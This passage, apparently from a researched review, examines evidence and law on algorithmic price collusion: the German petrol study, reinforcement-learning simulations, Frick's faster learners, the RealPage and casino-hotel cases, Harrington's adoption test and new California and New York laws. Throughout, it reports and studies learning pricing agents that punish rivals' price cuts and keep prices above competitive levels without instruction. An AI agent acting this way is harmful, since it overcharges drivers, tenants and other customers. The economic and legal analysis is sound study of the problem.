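*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on AI safety, still cites the earliest figure for duopolies, 28 percent, but omits that it applies only where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. It adds that the results "strongly suggest" the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The economists who did the study were more careful and wrote that they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

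### The link to the simulations

The 2020 simulations shaped the petrol study, because the economists based a test on them. In the simulations, profits hardly changed for the first 500,000 periods. If the stations' software was learning in a similar way, margins should have risen only after a delay.

In two-station markets where both stations had adopted, the estimated increase was 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after a year. The last figure has a standard error of 1.8 cents, so the size of the eventual rise is less certain than the delay. The economists then looked for something like a reward-punishment scheme. After both stations adopted, the chance that one would respond to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. They found no matching increase in how often one station followed the other's price rises.

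Undercutting also became rarer. Without software, the station that was usually more expensive charged less than its rival on about 10 percent of days. After both stations adopted software, that share fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, which is impossible from a starting point of 10 percent and shows how rough these estimates are. The economists concluded that the programs had learned from each other that undercutting was unprofitable.

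Pastorello and his three co-authors endorsed the connection in a joint paper with the petrol team (Assad, Calvano et al., 2021), where they describe the delay as in line with the simulations. The two teams also estimate from the 2020 figures that universal adoption could cost German drivers nearly 500 million euros a year.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

These findings fit learned tacit collusion, but they also fit a much simpler program, such as a vendor's rule that matches any nearby price cut within minutes. Two stations using this rule would soon find that discounts win no customers, although neither program had learned anything. Clark and Ershov themselves compare the observed response to price matching as well as to punishment. The petrol study also didn't test whether stations responded to a price rise with a cut, the odd behaviour that the October 2026 audit found in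 the simulated programs.

The programs may instead have failed to learn to compete. The petrol economists reject this explanation because margins would then have started high and fallen as the programs improved. That argument is less convincing now than in 2021. Prices also rose late in the 2020 simulations, yet the audit found that the finished programs missed profitable ways to cheat. A delayed rise could therefore come from programs that stop searching for better prices too early.

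The remaining possibility is that both stations bought the same program from a common vendor, and that it coordinated them or simply applied the same logic to both. This too would explain why nothing happens until the second station adopts. According to the January 2021 version, one vendor, Kalibrate, had contracts with two German brands, so shared software is plausible. Harrington (2024) treats the German case as an example of third-party software and writes that the program of the Danish firm a2i Systems was "widely adopted in Germany". But a2i told the petrol economists that it had never been active there, despite advertisements to the contrary.

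It is also unclear how such programs learn. The economists had a technical description of only one program, a2i's. In January 2021 they thought it looked closer to "passive learning", which adapts to what rivals have done and doesn't experiment. Two months later, in a joint paper, they and Pastorello and his colleagues wrote that the same description suggested learning by random experiments, as in the simulations. The difference matters because the 1990 theorem that sceptics relied on covers passive learners but not programs that experiment.

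The study gives good reason to think that margins rose where competing stations all changed their pricing technology, but much less evidence of why they rose. Clark and Ershov proposed that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether rivals used the same vendor and test the inferred adoption dates. No re-analysis of the adoption data seems to have appeared by late 2026. Researchers have used the same price records to study other questions. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), for example, uses them to study a change in German fuel-pricing rules that spring.

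*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, suggests another reason for caution. It found only limited evidence that algorithms promote collusion, because participants overrode their own algorithm or undercut a rival's, which discouraged further adoption. Petrol stations may be different, since one vendor told its customers that 80 to 90 percent of station owners keep the default settings.

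### The problem of time

The programs in the 2020 paper's main experiment needed about 850,000 periods to settle. A station that set one price an hour would go through 8,760 periods a year and take about 97 years to learn. At nine price changes a day, the average after a break in the German data, learning would take about 259 years. Yet margins in Germany rose within about a year.

The petrol economists avoid the conflict by assuming that a period lasts a few minutes, and they equate the 500,000 periods before profits change with "at least a year". That is roughly right for one-minute periods, which give about 11 months, but five-minute periods give almost five years. One minute is also too short for a station to learn much about how a price affects its sales. A vendor might shorten the process by training on past data or pooling the experience of many stations, but old data from human rivals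 would not show how another program retaliates.

Pastorello and his co-authors blamed the slowness on Q-learning and suspected that more advanced algorithms would learn to collude faster. Frick (2026) tested this in the same simulated market in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, dated April 2026 and revised in October. He thanks Pastorello and his three co-authors for comments.

Frick used soft actor-critic, a method that replaces Q-learning's table with neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price is in each situation. The other, the actor, chooses the price. The critic uses each observed profit to adjust its estimates for both the price charged and similar prices. The actor experiments more where the best price is still uncertain and less where it has already found a good one.

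These programs reached prices above the competitive level within 50,000 periods. Frick tested whether punishment kept prices high by forcing one program to make a single price cut, as in the 2020 paper, to the price that earned it the most in that period. The cut was unprofitable overall in 36 percent of the tests. In those cases the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

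This is much faster than Q-learning, but the result is weaker. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, compared with about 85 percent in the 2020 experiment and 40 percent for programs that choose prices at random. The share of unprofitable price cuts did not grow with training either. It was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Frick points out that most of the profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a percent. When he repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods in a row, 83 percent stayed unprofitable. This check is narrower than the October 2026 audit, which searched for the best possible plan.

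If firms set one price an hour, 50,000 periods take almost six years, so even this method is too slow to explain the timing in Germany. Frick's market also has identical firms, steady demand and no entry or exit. Language-model agents avoid the delay, but they cannot explain the German data, which end in 2018.

Frick mentions a more troubling result in a footnote. Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. It charged high prices unconditionally, without punishing anyone. By the four authors' definition this is spurious collusion, and a rival that experimented a little more could exploit it.

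### Online shops, Amazon sellers and rents

Field studies of other markets also find that software can raise prices, but through mechanisms that the 2020 paper did not examine. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers could change prices every hour and others only once a week, and the faster ones charged less. Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the slower firm knows that the faster firm's software will react to its price. A price cut would win few customers, so the slower firm keeps its price up, and the faster one can charge more too. They estimate that prices are about 5 percent higher than they would be if all firms set them at the same time.

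The firms in this model don't collude, and their software doesn't need to learn. The economists who studied the petrol stations tested the model's prediction that prices should rise when only one of two rivals has the faster technology. They found no change in the other station's margins and concluded that the model didn't seem to fit their market.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* (2024), Leon Musolff studied third-party Amazon sellers who use repricing software. Automation first lowers prices, because the programs undercut one another. Some sellers then add a rule that regularly resets their price to a high level, often at night when they have few sales to lose. Rivals' programs follow the price up, and the undercutting starts again from the higher price. This resembles Ezrachi and Stucke's third scenario, in which managers install software they expect to soften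 competition. People chose the resetting rule, so Musolff's evidence does not show programs learning the strategy on their own.

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024) studied American rental housing in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They combined hand-collected data on property managers' adoption of pricing software with market data from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others in good times and lowered them more in bad times, as one would expect if the software simply followed demand better. Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether rents were better explained by landlords each maximising their own profit, or by landlords with the same software maximising profit jointly. Joint maximisation fitted better, and they estimated that it cost tenants about $25 a month per apartment. They were testing for coordination through shared pricing software,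 not autonomous algorithmic collusion.

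## RealPage and the law on shared pricing software

The best-known American litigation over pricing algorithms also concerns apartment rents. RealPage, a Texas company, licenses software that recommends rents to apartment building owners and managers. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued it in August 2024, after tenants had filed their own suits.

### How the software is said to work

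A landlord who licenses the software gives RealPage access to its records, and the data refresh every night. In a public comment on the case, the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, lists both public data, such as floor plans and advertised rents, and private data, such as the rent a tenant pays after discounts, the date a lease ends and the number of people who have visited or applied. According to the complaint, RealPage uses competing landlords' private data to train its models and to recommend rents for particular apartments.

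The government also alleges that RealPage presses landlords to accept the recommendations, and Sethi describes the features it objects to. RealPage encourages landlords to turn on a setting that automatically accepts recommendations within certain limits. A property manager who overrides a recommendation must give "specific business commentary", which a RealPage pricing adviser reviews. Advisers may hold an "accountability conversation" with a landlord and can take continued refusals to a regional manager.

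RealPage argues in its defence that landlords reject its recommendations more often than they accept them. The government answers that landlords' rents are within 5 percent of the recommendation more than 85 percent of the time. Both statements can be true, because a landlord who charges $1,980 when the program recommends $2,000 has rejected the recommendation, but the program has still largely set the rent. As the American Antitrust Institute points out, the gap between the rent and the recommendation is better evidence of influence than the acceptance rate.

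In its August 2024 complaint, the government made three main claims. The first two, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, were that landlords unlawfully agreed to share private data through RealPage and that they agreed to use its software in a way that aligned their prices. The third, under Section 2, was that RealPage monopolised the market for such software, since rivals could not match its store of landlords' data. In January 2025 the government added several large landlords as defendants.

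### What counts as an agreement

The government would call this an agreement even if the landlords had never spoken to one another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), filed jointly with the Federal Trade Commission in a similar case about hotels, relies on *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to restrict later showings of certain films and telling them that the others had received it too. The distributors complied, and the Court held that knowing of the joint plan and taking part in it was enough to establish an agreement. The government argues that a vendor makes the same kind of proposal when it invites competitors to hand over their data and let one program guide their prices.

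The Justice Department adds that competitors may not agree even on a starting point for prices, so their freedom to depart from the recommendation is no defence. But a footnote limits the theory by distinguishing a "tacit agreement", which falls under Section 1, from "tacit collusion", which does not. Autonomous algorithmic collusion seems to be lawful under this distinction, because nobody has invited the firms to act together.

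### The hotel cases

Two appeals over Rainmaker, Cendyn's room-pricing software, have tested how much a plaintiff must allege. In the Las Vegas case, a district court dismissed the hotel guests' complaint, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined review in April 2026. Sethi takes the ruling to mean that competitors who subscribe to the same service are engaged only in parallel conduct. That reading may be too broad because, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*, the guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal.

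A district court also dismissed the Atlantic City guests' complaint, finding that it showed no agreement among the hotels, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The Third Circuit reversed that decision in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* on July 29, 2026. The complaint alleges that each hotel continuously supplied private prices and occupancy figures, knew that its rivals did the same, and accepted the pricing program's recommendations 90 percent of the time.

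The court also gave weight to the fact that casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8 percent while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. The court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping prices up in these conditions. This seems too strong, because a new hotel that opened in 2018 may account for some of the empty rooms, and a few sellers watching one another might keep prices high without an agreement. The alleged pooling of private data is better evidence of collusion.

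The hotels had adopted Rainmaker at various times between 2004 and 2018, which the district court thought inconsistent with a conspiracy. The Third Circuit looked instead at how they used it together from 2018 on. The appeals court added that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion might begin long after a firm installs one.

The ruling only lets the case proceed. The court assumed that the allegations were true and expressly drew no conclusion about how the software works. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Justice Department official Daniel Glad said in September 2026 that the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case. Still, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts. Claims tend to survive if competitors allegedly pooled private data that the program used in its recommendations,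 and tend to fail otherwise.

### The part the 2020 paper played

The simulations by Pastorello and his three co-authors have had little visible influence on this litigation. The Third Circuit opinion does not cite them, nor do the Justice Department's statement in the hotel case, the list of authorities in its 2023 memorandum on RealPage, or the American Antitrust Institute's comment on the RealPage settlement. Other filings might cite them, since many lawyers and economists have contributed to these cases. MLex's *Professors back reviving US price-fixing claims against MGM, Caesars, others* (2025), for instance, reports on a brief in which professors of law and economics warned of the risks of algorithmic pricing.

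The opinion does cite a 2025 article on the repricing industry by Philip Hanspach and Giacomo Calzolari, one of Pastorello's co-authors, but only to explain what a dynamic pricing algorithm is. For the claim that algorithms can overcome gaps in communication between colluding firms, it cites Brown and MacKay, although the firms in their model don't collude.

The absence is easy to understand because each firm in the 2020 simulations ran its own program, with no common vendor, pooled data or agreement. Plaintiffs in the rent and hotel cases have to show an agreement, and they rely on the common vendor and pooled data to do it.

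The paper could even help the defence. If separate programs can reach high prices by themselves, high prices are weaker evidence that anyone agreed to them.

### Harrington's test for coordinated adoption

A landlord may buy pricing software simply because it forecasts demand well. Harrington's *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024) proposes a way to distinguish such purchases from an agreement. Harrington had written a 2020 article with Pastorello and his three co-authors on the legal problem. The 2024 paper cites their simulations as part of the literature on learning algorithms, but sets that literature aside because a firm designs its own algorithm to profit from using it, whereas a vendor designs one to profit from selling it.

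In Harrington's model, demand for a firm's product is a − bp + dP, where p is its own price and P the average price of its rivals. The term a rises and falls with the strength of the market. Firms with the software can adjust their prices to a, while the others must charge one price throughout. The most a firm will pay for the software is

willingness to pay = profit with the software − profit without it

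Suppose firms decide independently whether to buy, and the vendor designs the program to charge high prices. Buyers gain because their rivals charge more. But a firm that stays out gains even more, since it faces the same expensive rivals and can undercut them. High prices therefore make the software *less* valuable to each buyer, and the vendor does best to keep the average price at the competitive level:

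average price = (μ + bc) / (2b − d)

Here μ is the average of a, and c is the unit cost. The share of firms that adopt does not appear in the formula. If firms instead coordinate their adoption, the vendor maximises the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. With μ = 10, b = 2, d = 1 and c = 1, the average price under independent adoption is 4.00 however many firms adopt. Under coordinated adoption, it is about 4.51 when half the firms adopt and 5.50 when all do.

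Harrington proposes examining whether adopters' prices rise with the share of firms that adopt. A court could obtain the prices and adoption dates from the vendor and its customers. He offers the result as circumstantial evidence to combine with other evidence, such as evidence that firms knew the vendor had offered all of them a program designed to soften competition.

The result contradicts the common intuition, which Sethi shares, that a vendor will recommend high prices to make its product more attractive. Sethi also recommends Harrington's test for cases about shared software, but if vendors raise prices even when firms adopt the software independently, a positive test would not show that the firms had agreed.

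The 2020 simulations suggest that the test could also give a false alarm if each firm's program learns tacit collusion. Prices may then rise as more firms use such programs, even though nobody coordinated their adoption. In small German petrol markets, margins rose only when every station adopted pricing software, which fits either explanation. The test is therefore most useful where other evidence shows that a vendor designed the pricing rule, rather than each program learning it separately.

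### The federal settlement and the states' cases

RealPage and the Justice Department signed a proposed settlement in November 2025. According to the American Antitrust Institute, the settlement bars RealPage from using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can still train its models on private data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, but the models must not identify local effects within a state. RealPage must also stop collecting private data by telephone survey, give landlords more control over price changes and stop discouraging them from rejecting recommendations.

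The institute sees several loopholes. A landlord may still enter what it knows about its competitors, including private data, and the software may use it. The definitions are also unclear: they could be read to bar RealPage from using any other landlord's private data, or to protect only properties outside the software's customer base, which would let RealPage go on pooling its own customers' data. The institute thinks the wording favours the stricter reading but wants the government to say so.

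Its more fundamental objection is that a vendor doesn't need private data to raise prices. Suppose RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord can guess that the others received similar advice, so each might safely raise rents by 10 percent. The settlement makes it easier to refuse a recommendation but does not forbid RealPage from giving all its customers the same pricing rule.

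If the stricter reading prevails, RealPage's program will rely more on public rents and each landlord's own records. That would make it somewhat more like the 2020 simulations, although the shared vendor would remain an important difference. Courts that look mainly for pooled data may find it harder to condemn future rent software.

Morrison Foerster reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the federal government reached a proposed decree with another large landlord in the RealPage litigation, and the District of Columbia obtained further settlements in its own case. A federal court also allowed a bipartisan group of state attorneys general to pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords.

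### New laws and the California petrol suit

California and New York have passed laws on shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitor data to influence prices. Firms may not use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and they may not coerce others into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

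New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from several owners. Neither this law nor California's clearly covers separate programs that learn to collude. Under California's law, such programs might not count as a common algorithm, and even firms that bought the same program would break the law only if they conspired or used coercion.

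In June 2026, in one of the first suits under AB 325, drivers sued Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP, 7-Eleven and others, which together run more than 1,700 filling stations in California. According to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026), the drivers allege that software from Kalibrate adjusted prices automatically using shared confidential data. They put the overcharge at up to 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33 cents for diesel.

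Kalibrate also had contracts with two German petrol brands during the period that Assad and her co-authors studied. This links the suit to their research but doesn't support the drivers' main allegation, because the German study had no evidence on whether stations shared confidential data.

The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines on exclusionary abuses deal with dominant firms that shut out competitors (Article 102 of the EU treaty), not with collusion.

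### Algorithms that nobody told to collude

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argued that American law does not cover collusion by learning algorithms and proposed a way to change that. The draft, dated May 2018, thanks Emilio Calvano for comments. It assumes that these algorithms can collude and leaves others to find out how easily they do so. The simulations published in 2020 supplied some of the missing evidence.

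Harrington imagines two managers who separately install learning programs they don't understand. Prices rise, and both managers are pleased. They have not communicated, and neither has committed to a common plan, so there is no agreement under Section 1. Harrington thinks the law requires communication because a court can see high prices but not a manager's strategy, which includes the threat that keeps rivals from cutting prices.

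An example shows why that threat matters. Two firms each earn 3 per period if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 4 for one period, a gain of 1. If the rival punishes it with two periods of low prices, it loses 1 in each. When profit next period is worth 80 percent of profit today, those losses are worth 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so undercutting is unprofitable. Someone who saw only the high prices would not know that undercutting would be punished.

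Because an algorithm's strategy exists in code, Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms whether or not the firms communicated. An authority could prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding the program data and observing the prices it sets. He admits that it is an open question whether this would work in practice, and proposes research on which algorithms to ban.

Later research has made that task look harder. A test based only on punishment of price cuts would prohibit the programs in the October 2026 audit, although they reacted to price rises in much the same way. It would also miss Frick's programs that charged high prices unconditionally, even though they may harm customers just as much. A ban on any algorithm that produces high prices would cover both kinds, but it would bring courts close to regulating prices, which they have long tried to avoid.

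Sethi thinks that no new prohibition is necessary. The law usually tolerates tacit collusion because courts can neither prove it reliably nor remedy it, but these reasons do not apply when an expert can test a firm's algorithm and a court can order the firm to replace it. Choosing a collusive algorithm is then avoidable and does not benefit customers, and Sethi argues that this is enough to turn lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement.

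His closest precedent is a case from the early 1990s about a shared database of air fares. Airlines used it to announce planned increases and to attach codes that rivals understood but travellers did not. They withdrew or delayed an increase if the others didn't follow. The government argued that customers gained little from these signals, and the airlines agreed to stop them. Because the case ended in a consent decree, it is weak authority for a new definition of agreement. The airlines also sent their signals deliberately, whereas the owner of a learning program may not know what it will do.

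Sethi would have courts run self-learning programs in a simulated market to see whether they settle on rewards and punishments. The main support for this is the 2020 paper, which the article calls a "landmark study", and its test with a forced price cut. The audit has made that test look unreliable as evidence of punishment. Sethi's legal argument might still hold with a different test, such as one that compares a program's prices with those of an equally capable program that does not collude, but someone would have to decide which program is the right comparison.

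Courts have not yet gone as far as Sethi wants, even when people wrote the pricing strategy themselves. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie predicted when other retailers would follow a price increase, raised prices in those cases and reversed the increase if they did not. It says this earned Amazon over $1 billion between 2016 and 2018. In 2024 a court let the claim proceed, but Sethi reports that it treated Nessie as the conduct of a single firm. The claim came under the Federal Trade Commission Act and depended on evidence that Amazon intended to harm competition. The owner of a self-learning program like those in the 2020 simulations might leave no such evidence.
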